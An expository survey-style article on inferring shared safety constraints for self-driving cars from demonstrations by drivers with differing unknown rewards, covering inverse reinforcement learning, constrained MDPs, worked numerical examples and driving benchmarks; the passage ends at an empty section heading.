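# Learning safe driving from demonstrations when each driver's preferences are unknown

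## What drivers' demonstrations contain: goals, styles and shared constraints

Learning from demonstration is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns how to act by studying someone who already acts well. Human drivers are the natural demonstrators for self-driving cars, but they have different destinations, and some are in more of a hurry than others. Most still keep to common limits, such as not crashing and leaving room to the car in front. Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize a numerical score, called the reward, and safe reinforcement learning adds limits, called constraints, that the system must respect. In these terms, drivers have different unknown rewards but share one set of constraints. The task is to recover those constraints without first learning each driver's reward.

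*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the task with a four-way intersection. One driver turns left and another turns right, but both keep their distance from other cars and stay in the correct lane. The self-driving car must go straight, so copying either driver would take it down the wrong road. It could still use what the two drives have in common, but the recordings don't identify those parts. The left-turning driver's recording shows her turn, speed and following distance without indicating which she chose for this trip and which she would have kept to wherever she was going.

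### Writing the reward by hand

Specifying by hand what a car should aim at, instead of learning it from drivers, is difficult for several reasons given by Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. The designer has to measure many attributes of driving (progress, collisions, legality, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passenger's experience, the effects on everyone outside) and combine them into a single number, the reward. Passengers, regulators, nearby cyclists and others all have a stake in that number, and their interests vary by region and by vehicle. Knox and colleagues found no research on how to measure whether one reward serves these people better than another. Most of the value of a trip also arrives at its end, which tempts designers to add small bonuses and penalties along the way for behaviour that looks like good driving. These can easily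 have unintended effects. A penalty for changing lanes, for instance, also discourages moving over to give an erratic pedestrian more room.

Knox and colleagues then compared how published rewards score a car that drives well for half its route and then crashes with how they score a car that stays parked. Of the nine rewards that allowed the calculation, seven scored the crashing car higher. They also calculated how rare crashes must be before each reward favours driving over staying parked. Even the strictest reward favoured driving for a car that crashed some 2,000 times as often as their estimate for a drunk American driver aged 16 or 17. That estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where real-world standards hardly apply. One objection to the test is that a heavy crash penalty may teach a clumsy beginner never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that training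 can start from a better policy, or with a light penalty that rises as the driving improves. All eight research teams that described their design process to them had tuned their rewards by trial and error.

Later work has done more to describe the problems of reward design than to solve them. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, sort the usual reward terms into safety, progress, comfort and traffic rules, and describe one way these can conflict: if the reward function penalizes every second of waiting, it can penalize a long wait behind a stationary obstacle more than hitting it. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that researchers still add several objectives into one number, which hides the trade-offs between them. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scalar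 Rewards*, argue that such weighted sums lose the order of priority among the objectives and often yield policies that break safety limits. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, report that even experts commonly design reward functions by trial and error, though the studies they cite for this date from 2023.

Constraints are also hard to write by hand. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the right gap when merging onto a highway depends on speed, traffic and weather. Drivers adjust the gap without being able to state the rule, which is why researchers are interested in inferring constraints from how people drive.

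### Terms and symbols

A state s describes where the car is, how fast it is moving and what the surrounding traffic is doing. An action a is something the car can do in that state, such as braking or turning. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. A demonstration is a recorded or simulated drive, or the policy that produced it. The reward r(s, a) is a number that represents the driver's preferences about destination, speed and comfort.

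Driving style is the part of the reward that concerns how to drive rather than where to go. *STAGE* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines it more loosely, and closer to everyday usage, as the preferences that drivers maintain out of experience, habit and need, which typically show as degrees of aggressiveness. Style in this sense can be hard to separate from safety, because following closely is a mark of an aggressive style but may also breach a safety limit.

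A Markov decision process puts these pieces together. It consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities P with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution μ₀ of starting states, a reward, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, by which each moment counts a little less than the moment before. A policy's return is its expected discounted total of reward:

G_r(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]

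A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds costs c₁, …, cₙ and a threshold ξⱼ for each. A policy satisfies the constraints if

Jⱼ(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ cⱼ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξⱼ for every j.

The policy must stay below each threshold, no matter how much reward it could gain by exceeding it. If progress and risk were instead combined in a weighted sum, enough progress could offset any amount of risk.

The E in the second formula is an average over drives, so a single drive may exceed the threshold if others stay far enough below it. This is a cumulative constraint, which some of the literature calls soft. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) gives a practical reason for using such constraints, which is that sensors are noisy and even expert drivers lapse now and then. A hard constraint forbids a state or action outright. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*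 (2020) connects the two through the threshold, since a threshold of zero forbids every action with a cost above zero. An average seems reasonable for time spent a little too close to the car ahead, but much less so for hitting a pedestrian, since any threshold above zero permits the event at some frequency.

To compare policies the learner needs measurements. Let f(s, a) be a list of d measured quantities, or features, each between 0 and 1. The policy's feature expectations are their expected discounted totals:

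f(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ f(sₜ, aₜ) ]

A policy's feature expectations, f(π), summarize its driving in d numbers. Lindner and colleagues assume that each cost is a weighted sum of features, cⱼ(s, a) = φⱼ · f(s, a), with weights φⱼ that the learner does not know. Since the expectation of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the expectations, Jⱼ(π) = φⱼ · f(π), so whether a policy is safe depends on the policy only through its feature expectations. With finitely many states and actions, the assumption rules nothing out, because each state-action pair can serve as its own feature. On a real road, someone has to choose the features, and a learner cannot discover a limit on something that none of them captures.

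Imitation learning, one of three established ways to use demonstrations, trains a policy to copy the demonstrated actions directly. Small copying errors can take the car into situations that no demonstrator met, where it makes further errors. A car trained only on demonstrations of turns also has no example to follow when it must go straight.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal or nearly so. This reward is never unique, because a reward of zero everywhere makes all behaviour optimal, as Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) note in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*.

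Constraint inference estimates constraints, not only a reward. The results can be ambiguous, because a street that a driver never enters may be closed to her, or she may have no reason to go there. Liu and colleagues note in their survey that many combinations of reward and constraint explain the same drives, and that algorithms in this field usually avoid this problem by assuming the reward is known. That assumption does not hold at the intersection, where the reward is unknown.

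### The problem stated formally

The learner receives k demonstrations, the policies π₁*, …, πₖ*. Behind them stand k unknown rewards r₁, …, rₖ, one for each driver, and a single set of unknown costs c₁, …, cₙ with unknown thresholds ξ₁, …, ξₙ, the same for all. Every demonstrated policy satisfies the constraints. It need not be the best policy for its driver's reward. Then comes an evaluation reward r_eval, the new goal or preference that the car must serve, and the learner has to find the policy π that solves

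maximise G_r_eval(π) subject to Jⱼ(π) ≤ ξⱼ for j = 1, …, n.

If the costs and thresholds were known, this would be a standard problem. Without them, the learner cannot determine the true safe set, which contains every policy that satisfies the real constraints. It has to use an inferred safe set, which contains the policies its method permits based on the demonstrations. An inferred set that is too large allows the car to do something dangerous, while one that is too small may leave it stuck at the junction. Lindner and colleagues build their inferred set from mixtures of the demonstrated policies.

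Lindner and colleagues' approach assumes that every demonstrator is safe, which they list among its main limitations. Real drivers speed and tailgate, and if a learner treats their drives as safe, its inferred safe set will include speeding and tailgating too.

### Three drivers and two hidden limits

A small invented example makes the problem concrete. Two features describe each driver. The first, x, is the share of driving time spent at a short gap to the car ahead. The second, y, is mean speed as a fraction of the maximum. Feature expectations as defined above are totals and not shares, but multiplying by 1 − γ converts them, a normalisation that Liu and colleagues also use in their survey. With γ = 0.99, a driver who sat at a short gap from start to finish would run up a total of 100, so a driver with a total of 20 has x = 0.2. (Because of the discount, early minutes weigh somewhat more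 in this share than late ones.)

The true constraints are x ≤ 0.2 and y ≤ 0.8. The learner sees neither of them. It sees only this:

| Driver | x (share of time at a short gap) | y (mean speed) |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0.4 |
| Ben | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Cem | 0.1 | 0.8 |

All three drivers comply with the constraints. Ben is exactly at the limit for short gaps and Cem is exactly at the limit for speed, while Ana drives far below the speed limit because she likes to drive slowly. But the learner cannot distinguish her 0.4 from Cem's 0.8 in this respect, since each is just the speed at which a driver settled. If it had information that Cem was in a great hurry, it could infer that something other than his own preferences kept him at 0.8, but it has no such information. Because both constraints are cumulative, Ben may well have spent 30 per cent of a particular drive too close to the car in front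 and still have complied.

### Why the split matters

A passenger who gets carsick may want a gentler ride, and one who is late for a train may want a faster one, but neither preference should change how near the car may come to a collision. *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that learns how much weight each passenger gives to speed, smooth acceleration and freedom from motion sickness, while keeping the weight on collision risk fixed. Because the other terms can still outweigh collision risk, a separate supervisor checks the planned path over the next second and a half and overrides the command if the check fails. Mo and colleagues tested the system in simulation on three invented passengers, each at three levels of susceptibility to motion sickness. The passengers' mean emotion score rose in seven of the nine combinations.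 No collisions occurred, and the supervisor stepped in during about 1.6 per cent of the frames recorded in learning. They claim no formal guarantee of safety, because the check relies on predictions of what other cars will do.

Speed can be a matter of both style and safety. The passenger's preference for speed is a weight to learn, but no passenger can make the planner exceed 25 metres per second. A constraint is a limit that stays the same when the reward changes, so the quantity alone does not determine whether something is style or safety.

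In other designs, the safety limit itself varies. *Drive My Way* (2026) adapts to a user's spoken or written wishes. The safety term of its reward requires a minimum time to collision (the seconds until two vehicles would collide if both kept their current speed and course), and that minimum depends on the user's instruction about style. Experts review the resulting rewards, but a request for brisker driving can still reduce the safety margin.

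Writing the shared limits into a single reward as a fixed penalty can fail when the rewards change, as a small example in the survey by Liu and colleagues shows. A short route through a certain spot earns 10 and a longer route around it earns 9, yet the expert always goes around. A learner can explain this by a ban on the spot or by a penalty of, say, 1.5 for passing through it, which lowers the short route's reward to 8.5. If the reward for the longer route then falls to 8, a car following the ban still goes around, but a car following the penalty drives through the spot because 8.5 is more than 8.

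A better-chosen penalty will not always help. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some CMDPs, every reward that IRL could infer from an optimal driver also makes some unsafe policy optimal. Suppose a driver can take a quick road with a risk cost of 1 or a slow road with none, and the average risk cost must not exceed 0.2. A driver who likes speed does best, within that limit, by taking the quick road on one trip in five. A reward alone makes that mixture optimal only if it scores the two roads equally, and then taking the quick road every time is also optimal. Lindner and colleagues also prove that a penalty shared between drivers may not exist, even when their rewards are known. If a second driver values the quick road twice as much as the first, the penalty must be twice as large to make the two roads equal for her, although both drivers have the same limit of 0.2.

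## One reward per driving style: the highway simulator of 2004

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) proposed inferring a driver's reward from a demonstration of her driving. Both of them could drive, but they did not believe they could write down a reward for driving well. Replaying a recorded drive would not work either, because the traffic is different every time. They tried their approach on a simulated highway with five driving styles, some of them deliberately dangerous.

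### The simulator and the algorithm

The simulated car travels at a fixed 25 metres per second, faster than all the others on a three-lane road. Its five actions are to steer into any of the three lanes or to drive on the left or right verge. Since it cannot brake, leaving the road is sometimes the only way to avoid a crash. Fifteen features describe each moment. Five record which lane or verge the car is in, and ten record the distance to the nearest car in its lane, in whole car lengths from −7 to +2, where zero means a collision.

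Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features, r(s) = w · f(s), with unknown weights w whose absolute values add up to at most 1. A policy's return is then w · f(π), by the same step that turned costs into weighted feature expectations. It follows that a learner can do as well as the driver without knowing what she wanted. If the learner's feature expectations lie within a distance ε of hers, f(π_E), then whatever her weights are,

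|w · f(π) − w · f(π_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖f(π) − f(π_E)‖ ≤ ε.

The algorithm looks for such a policy in rounds:

1. Pick any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights w, of length at most 1, under which the driver outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin: t = max_w min_j w · (f(π_E) − f(πⱼ)).
3. If t is no greater than ε, stop.
4. Otherwise compute the best policy for the reward w · f, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

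The result is a collection of policies. A designer can inspect them and pick one, as Abbeel and Ng did in the highway simulator after 30 rounds, or compute the mixture whose feature expectations come closest to the driver's. A mixture picks one policy at random at the start of a drive and follows it until the end, so its feature expectations are a weighted average of its members'.

Abbeel and Ng prove that with d features the loop ends after a number of rounds of order d/((1−γ)²ε²) · log(d/((1−γ)ε)). They also prove that m ≥ 2d/(ε(1−γ))² · log(2d/δ) recorded drives are enough to come within ε of the driver's return with probability 1 − δ. For 15 features, a tolerance of 0.05 per time step and 95 per cent confidence, the second formula gives about 77,000 drives. That is probably far more than necessary, since a few demonstrations came close to the expert's performance in a separate test on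 a grid. But the highway experiment used only one two-minute drive per style, so the theorem does not guarantee its results, and the evidence for them is the experiment's measurements.

The guarantee also concerns the driver's return under her own reward, so if she enjoys hitting other cars, a learner that meets the guarantee will hit them too.

### Collisions copied as faithfully as courtesy

One of the two authors drove each style in the simulator. The table gives the share of time that the driver and the learned policy each spent in collision, and the weight on collisions in the learned reward.

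| Style | How the driver drove | Driver's collisions | Learned collisions | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | Avoid collisions first of all, then prefer lanes further right, and any lane to the verge | 0.0000 | 0.0001 | −0.0767 |
| Nasty | Hit as many cars as possible | 0.1167 | 0.1332 | +0.2340 |
| Right lane nice | Keep right, leave the road to avoid cars | 0.0000 | 0.0000 | −0.1056 |
| Right lane nasty | Drive on the right verge, return to the road to hit cars | 0.0600 | 0.0569 | +0.1079 |
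| Middle lane | Stay in the middle and ignore everyone | 0.0600 | 0.0542 | +0.0094 |

The learned nasty driver spends about 14 per cent more time in collision than its teacher. This is a success as a test of imitation, since Abbeel and Ng included unsafe styles to find out whether the algorithm could mimic any style. But the same procedure produced both the courteous driver and the one that rams other cars, with only the two minutes of input changed. Collision is one of fifteen features, and the algorithm gives it a positive or negative weight depending on which fits the demonstration. The model has no separate way to represent a limit that all five drivers should have kept.

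A reward can still capture something that raw counts miss. The right-lane-nasty driver and the middle-lane driver were in collision for exactly the same share of the time, one because he was hunting other cars and the other because he ignored them. The learned weights differ by a factor of more than ten, in the direction one would expect. (Abbeel and Ng give no guarantee for the weights, only for the behaviour, so this may be partly luck.)

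The nice driver put avoiding collisions before any preference about lanes, but the learned reward allows a trade-off between the two. A moment of collision lowers the reward by 0.0767, while a moment on the right verge instead of in the right lane lowers it by 0.0353. On those weights alone, a tenth of a second of collision lowers the reward about as much as two tenths of a second on the verge. The published table omits the weights on nine of the fifteen features, most of them distances to other cars, so the actual ratio was probably different.

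The matching criterion also gives errors in every feature the same weight. The nice driver spent 13 per cent of his time in the left lane and the learned policy spent 9 per cent, which is a harmless difference. An error of the same size in the collision column would count equally towards ε, but the car would spend 4 per cent of its time hitting others.

Later work made the driving more realistic but still learned one reward per style. In *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (2012), Levine and Koltun used a simulator in which people worked the accelerator, brakes and steering. They used sixteen 13-second examples to learn rewards for an aggressive driver who cuts others off, an evasive driver who goes fast but leaves plenty of room, and a tailgater. The learned reward is high just behind other cars for the tailgater and just in front of them for the aggressive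 driver. They then compared the learned drivers with human drives held back from training. The learned tailgater spent 111 seconds within two car lengths behind another car, against 99.5 for the human, and the learned evasive driver spent 7.2 seconds there, against 4.5. Levine and Koltun call the statistics similar, which is fair for a test of style, although the learned evasive driver was less careful than the human. *Learning Driving Styles for Autonomous Vehicles from Demonstration* (2015), by Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, applied the approach to data from real drivers, again with a cost function for each driver's style.

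### When the demonstrator is safe and the reward is not

Leaving out the rammers and tailgaters is not enough to guarantee safety. Even from a safe driver's demonstrations, IRL can infer a reward that also makes an unsafe policy optimal, as the example of the quick road and the slow one showed. Lindner and colleagues use a smaller, more extreme case in their proof.

Consider a problem with one state, two actions, a₁ and a₂, and a discount factor of zero, so that only the immediate choice counts. The first cost is 1 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, the second cost is the reverse, and both thresholds are ½. The actions could be two streets in a town that wants to spread its traffic. Mill Street and Park Street are the only ways home, and no driver may take either one on more than half of her trips. A safe policy needs π(a₁) ≤ ½ and π(a₂) ≤ ½. Because the two probabilities add up to 1, the only safe policy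 chooses each action with probability ½.

When IRL is applied to a driver who tosses the coin, the inferred reward has to make the toss optimal. It must therefore score Mill Street and Park Street equally, because if it scored one higher, always taking that street would beat the toss. But equal scores make every policy optimal, including taking Mill Street every day, which incurs twice the permitted cost. This is Lindner and colleagues' Proposition 1. It reflects the fact that a Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that involves no chance, while in some constrained Markov decision processes every safe policy involves chance.

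The proposition is about what the inferred reward permits, and it permits the coin toss too, so a planner that happened to choose the coin toss would be safe. Safety therefore depends on how one gets from the reward to a policy, and the algorithm of 2004 can produce a safe one in this example. Suppose it starts with "always Mill Street". The weights that favour the driver most reward Park Street, so the next policy is "always Park Street". After that, no weights give the coin-tosser a higher score than both policies, so the margin is zero and the loop stops. Both policies are unsafe, which leaves a designer who picks one by inspection with no safe choice. An equal mixture of the two, however, reproduces the driver's feature expectations exactly, and it is as safe as she is because costs depend only on feature expectations.

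Matching a safe driver's features therefore preserves safety to within the tolerance, but only while the car's goal is the same as the driver's. Once the car is given a new evaluation reward, it has no demonstration to match, and it keeps only as much of her caution as the inferred reward contains.

The other way out is to change the planner. Many IRL methods add a bonus for randomness, measured by the entropy H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a) and multiplied by a constant β > 0. With this bonus the best policy in the town takes each street with a probability proportional to exp(r(a)/β), so equal rewards give the fair coin toss and nothing else. The counterexample disappears. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version. If the regularizer (the term added to the objective, here the entropy bonus)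 is strictly convex, and a standard condition on the feasible policies holds, a constrained problem has exactly the same solution as an unconstrained one with the reward

r(s, a) − Σⱼ λⱼ cⱼ(s, a),

for some multipliers λⱼ ≥ 0. Without the regularizer, every solution of the constrained problem still solves the penalized one, but the penalized one can have further solutions, and those may be unsafe. Proposition 1 therefore holds for IRL as Lindner and colleagues define it and not for every method that goes by the name.

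The entropy bonus keeps the probability of every action above zero. If β is 1 and the car chooses between two actions that are equally attractive except that one carries a penalty of 10, it will take the penalized action about once in 22,000 choices. A car that faces this choice ten times a second will take that action about once every 37 minutes, which is tolerable if the penalty is for leaving a slightly short gap but not if it is for hitting a pedestrian. Other regularizers, such as the sparse Tsallis entropy that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour mention, give fewer actions a nonzero probability.

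### One penalty for two drivers

Proposition 2 concerns the search for a shared penalty, ĉ, that we can add to any driver's own reward to make her drive safely. Suppose a calm driver in the same town gets a reward of 1 from either street, while a hurried driver gets 0 from Mill Street and 1 from Park Street, which is faster. Both obey the rule, so they both toss the coin.

The calm driver's toss is optimal only if the penalty is the same on both streets. But then the hurried driver prefers Park Street by 1 point and takes it every time. Raising the Park Street penalty by 1 would balance her choice, but the calm driver would then always take Mill Street, so no ĉ works for both. Adding entropy doesn't solve this either. With β = 1 and equal penalties, the hurried driver takes Park Street on 73 per cent of her trips, which is more than the permitted half.

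In real driving, a very large shared penalty can enforce a hard constraint. If rewards per step lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.99, no driver can gain more than 100 by breaking the ban once, so a penalty above 100 deters every driver, provided that a permitted action is always available and the planner has no entropy bonus. A penalty works less well for a budget, such as the quick road's limit of one trip in five. A penalty larger than the road's advantage keeps the driver off it altogether, a smaller one lets her use it every day, and an equal one leaves her indifferent. A very large penalty is safe here, but it turns the budget into a ban. In the town with two streets it is not even safe, because she has to take one of them. The two propositions are therefore a weak argument against learning "do not crash" as a penalty, and a much stronger one against learning cumulative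 limits on following distance or speed that way. Lindner and colleagues suspect that a penalty of the wrong size caused many of the violations that IRL produced in their driving tests.

A penalty may also fail when the road or the car changes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour warn against ignoring the constraints and simply learning the penalized reward, because nothing guarantees that it will suit new transition probabilities or new limits. For that, they prove, one must recover the driver's true reward up to a constant. (Their own learner is told the costs and thresholds and has only the reward to find, the reverse of the problem at the intersection.)

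Learned constraints have this problem too. The ban in the example from Liu and colleagues still applies under new dynamics and new rewards, but it may no longer be the right ban. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025) argues that constraint inference approximates the set of states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the set of failures itself. For a car, that set includes the crash and the states in which it is already too late to brake, so it depends on the brakes. A ban learned from cars that stop quickly would be too small for a loaded van. The paper suggests collecting demonstrations under a variety of dynamics, learning a constraint for each, and keeping only what they all forbid. It also notes that the usual argument for transferring rewards tacitly assumes that the features do not depend on the dynamics. On this evidence, constraints have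 a clear advantage over penalties when only the driver's wishes change, but a less certain one when the vehicle or the traffic changes.

The most direct reply to Proposition 2 is *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023). They learn one cost function c for all tasks but multiply it by a different number λᵢ for each, so task i has the reward rᵢ − λᵢc. The proposition rules out a single fixed penalty, but their penalty varies by task. In the town, a cost of 1 on Park Street and 0 on Mill Street works, with a multiplier of 1 for the hurried driver and 0 for the calm one.

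The reply works against the proposition as Lindner and colleagues state it, but not against every variation. If a third driver preferred Mill Street by one point, the same cost would need a multiplier of −1 to balance her choice. That multiplier would reward her for using Park Street, and Kim and colleagues do not allow negative multipliers. One cost is enough when there is a single limit, as on the quick road, but the town has two limits, and representing them takes two costs, each with its own multiplier.

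Even with the right multiplier, the safe mixture is only one of several optimal policies, as in Proposition 1. Kim and colleagues' planner handles this by raising λ while the policy's cost is above the tolerance, lowering it when the cost is below, and returning an equal mixture of all the policies produced along the way. This is constrained reinforcement learning, which uses the penalty as a tool for solving the problem and recalculates it for each new reward. Kim and colleagues accept the proposition and use it to explain why plain IRL on the pooled demonstrations is insufficient. Their own method avoids the difficulty partly because it requires more information, namely the reward of every demonstrated task.

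## Constraints from highway traffic when the driver's reward is assumed

Most research on constraint inference, including Kim and colleagues' method, assumes the reward is known. Constraints can then be inferred from what a driver doesn't do. If she would gain by going faster but never does, something is presumably stopping her. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this reasoning into a calculation that much of the later work on highway traffic builds on. The accuracy of the calculation depends on how well the researchers guess what the driver would gain.

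### From unused options to bans

Scobee and Sastry start with a reward and a model of the task that lacks the unknown constraints. Let ξ be a trajectory, meaning one complete drive as a sequence of states and actions, R(ξ) its total reward, and C a set of forbidden state-action pairs. They assume that the driver favours rewarding trajectories without always picking the best one:

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if C permits ξ, and 0 otherwise.

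This is the maximum-entropy model of behaviour. The normalising sum Z(C) adds up exp(R(ξ)) over all permitted trajectories, so that the probabilities total 1.

Suppose a driver can travel at 80, 100 or 120 km/h, with assumed rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and she always chooses 100. If no speed is forbidden, Z = e⁰ + e¹ + e² ≈ 11.11, and her choice has a probability of 2.72/11.11, or 24 per cent, under the model. If 120 is forbidden, Z drops to 3.72 and the probability rises to 73 per cent. The log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability of the observed trips under the model, rises by ln(11.11/3.72) ≈ 1.09 per trip.

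The numerator stays the same because a ban is not allowed to rule out a demonstrated trip. A ban can only remove positive terms from Z. Forbidding anything that no demonstrator did but that has nonzero probability under the model therefore always raises the likelihood. If the forbidden trajectories had a total probability of p, the log-likelihood gain per trip is −ln(1 − p). Forbidding 80 as well adds another 0.31 and leaves the driver only one choice, which then has a probability of 1. The likelihood alone is therefore highest when every state-action pair missing from the recordings is banned.

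One remedy is to choose only from a list of plausible constraints. Another is to subtract a penalty for the size of the set, which Liu and colleagues write in their survey as a weight α times |C|. Scobee and Sastry add bans one at a time and stop early:

1. Compute how likely a trajectory is, under the current bans, to include each state, action or feature.
2. Of those that no demonstration includes, pick the likeliest as the next ban.
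3. Compute how far the ban reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the mismatch between the demonstrated trajectories and the model's predictions.
4. If the reduction is no greater than a set threshold, discard the ban and stop. Otherwise keep it and return to step 1.

The test used a simulated 9-by-9 grid, 100 demonstrations and a threshold of 0.1. The inferred bans were all real, but the algorithm missed a forbidden diagonal move that led away from the goal. Nobody would have made that move even if it were allowed, so its absence from the demonstrations did not suggest a ban. The omission does no harm while the goal stays the same, but a car evaluated with a new reward might make the forbidden move. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model fitted the data closely, but many of its bans were false.

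Scobee and Sastry also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor. The algorithm located the obstacle, though it missed some of its cells and banned three free ones. They had first estimated the reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle, rather than guessing it. Researchers who study drivers have no such baseline, because they cannot record the same people on a road where crashes do no harm and traffic rules do not apply.

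### A taste for calm becomes a speed limit

Suppose instead that the driver prefers 100, so that her true rewards for 80, 100 and 120 are 0, 2 and 0. The model then predicts that she will choose 100 on 79 per cent of trips and 120 on only 11 per cent. Forbidding 120 raises the log-likelihood by about 0.11 per trip, exactly as much as forbidding 80. Nearly all of the gain of 1.09 therefore came from assuming that she prefers to go faster.

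Because she always makes the same choice, the reduction in divergence in step 3 equals the gain per trip. No threshold is right for every driver. At a threshold of 0.2, the true rewards produce no ban, while the assumed rewards produce a ban on 120 and then one on 80. At 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used for their grid, even the true rewards produce both bans, because her choices are more regular than rewards of 0, 2 and 0 predict. With rewards of 0, 5 and 0, the gain falls below 0.01.

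Recording more trips makes the error look better supported. After 100 trips, the false speed limit has raised the total log-likelihood by 109. Under the assumed rewards, however, a driver who wanted to go faster but faced a limit of 100 should still choose 80 on 27 per cent of trips, so twenty trips in a row at 100 would have a probability of about 0.002. An analyst might conclude that the rewards are wrong, but the algorithm treats them as fixed and can only add another ban.

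The opposite error is more dangerous. Suppose the driver prefers to drive at 120 but obeys a limit, and the researchers assume she prefers 100. The gain from the correct ban is then only 0.11, so at a threshold of 0.2 the algorithm does not learn the limit. A car later carrying a passenger in a hurry would drive at 120.

Other drivers can correct the false limit, because a single recorded trip at 120 rules out a ban on that speed. But one speeding driver also removes a real limit. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge that the method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration obeys it perfectly. The same likelihood is also used to sort mixed drivers by preference, a harder problem in which the rewards are also unknown.

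### Human drivers and a planner that prefers the speed limit

*How To Not Drive* (Rezaee and Yadmellat, 2021) adapted Scobee and Sastry's approach to human drivers on the US 101 highway, using overhead camera recordings from the public NGSIM dataset. Rezaee and Yadmellat assumed that drivers want little jerk (sudden changes in acceleration), a speed close to the limit, and a position close to their lane five seconds ahead. They consider such a cost function relatively easy to design for most driving tasks, and the constraints the hard part. The flawed rewards that Knox and colleagues examined suggest that designing a reward is harder than that, although it is easier if the reward no longer has to cover safety.

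For each recorded situation, a planner generates 91 candidate paths from 7 lateral positions and 13 speeds, discards those that break the current constraint, and picks the best of the rest. A neural network trained on the recordings then scores how closely each moment of that path resembles human driving. A second network learns to distinguish the unfamiliar moments, which count as forbidden behaviour, from everything the human drivers did, which counts as permitted. The planner then runs again.

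A single driver who likes to stay below the speed limit need not lead the method to infer a false ban on driving faster, because other drivers' demonstrations include higher speeds. The method would still treat a habit that most drivers share as a constraint if the assumed reward favoured breaking it.

With the learned constraint, the planner's path ended in a collision in 0.5 per cent of tests and left the road in 0.3 per cent. In another 1.6 per cent the planner found no permitted path, which Rezaee and Yadmellat attribute to overly restrictive constraints. These figures are hard to interpret because each test covered a single plan and the other cars followed their recorded paths without reacting. If a car needed a fresh plan every five seconds and one plan in 200 ended in a collision, it would crash about once every 17 minutes, although replanning and the reactions of other drivers would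 prevent some of those crashes. Rezaee and Yadmellat give no figures for the same planner without the learned constraint, so it is unclear how much the constraint improved safety.

### Real traffic with trained demonstrators

In *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built a driving test from highD, a set of drone recordings of German highways. They cut the recordings into 3,041 scenarios and let a learner control one car while the others follow their recorded paths. One version has a speed limit of 40 metres per second (144 km/h), and another requires the learner's car to stay at least 20 metres from other cars.

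The demonstrations come from trained agents driving among human traffic. The researchers did not use the human drivers as demonstrators because nobody knows which constraints they followed, so nobody could check a constraint inferred from their driving. Instead, they trained agents with the true limit and discarded any drive that broke it. The task is to reach the destination without crashing, leaving the road or running out of time, and the learner receives the same reward as the agents. The benchmark thus tests constraint inference in the favourable case where the assumed reward is correct.

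The table shows how often the learned policies broke the limit at some point in a drive, and the average reward they collected before any violation.

| Method | Speed limit broken | Distance limit broken | Reward, speed test | Reward, distance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty added to the reward | 14% | 19% | −19.3 | −17.0 |
| Classifier separating demonstrations from the learner's drives | 33% | 33% | −0.3 | 3.8 |
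| Maximum likelihood, extended from Scobee and Sastry | 31% | 41% | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| Maximum likelihood with a range of possible constraints | 24% | 31% | −0.9 | 4.6 |

The penalty method broke the limits least often but frequently left the road. The other three methods broke them in roughly 25% to 40% of drives, even though the reward was correct and the demonstrators complied with the limits. Differences among those three are uncertain because the researchers trained each method with only three random seeds and the rewards varied by about 11 points either way.

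Liu and colleagues chose the limits for practical reasons. They tried speed limits of 30 and 35 metres per second, but many cars in the recordings were already going faster when their scenario began. They also tried minimum distances of 40 and 60 metres. At the recordings' average speed of about 30 metres per second, 60 metres matches the common advice to stay two seconds behind the car ahead, but the agents learned to drive off the road to keep such a gap. The researchers settled on 20 metres, which is two thirds of a second at that speed. This limit works as a hidden rule for a learner to discover, but it is not evidence of what distance is safe.

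Two other tests in the benchmark are relevant to the weaknesses of the likelihood. On small grids, the learned bans usually covered more than the true ones, even for methods that penalise the size of the set. In a simulated robot task, violations increased as more demonstrations broke the rule. The maximum-likelihood method was affected least, but it also did much worse when 80 per cent of demonstrations contained a violation.

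Later papers reuse the highD tests. *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) runs them with ten random seeds and a version of the model suited to unpredictable traffic, since Scobee and Sastry's formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports fewer violations and higher rewards than earlier methods. It describes its data as human driver trajectories but also reports that they were prepared as in the benchmark, where the surrounding traffic came from human drivers and the demonstrations came from trained agents.

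### Following distance as a budget

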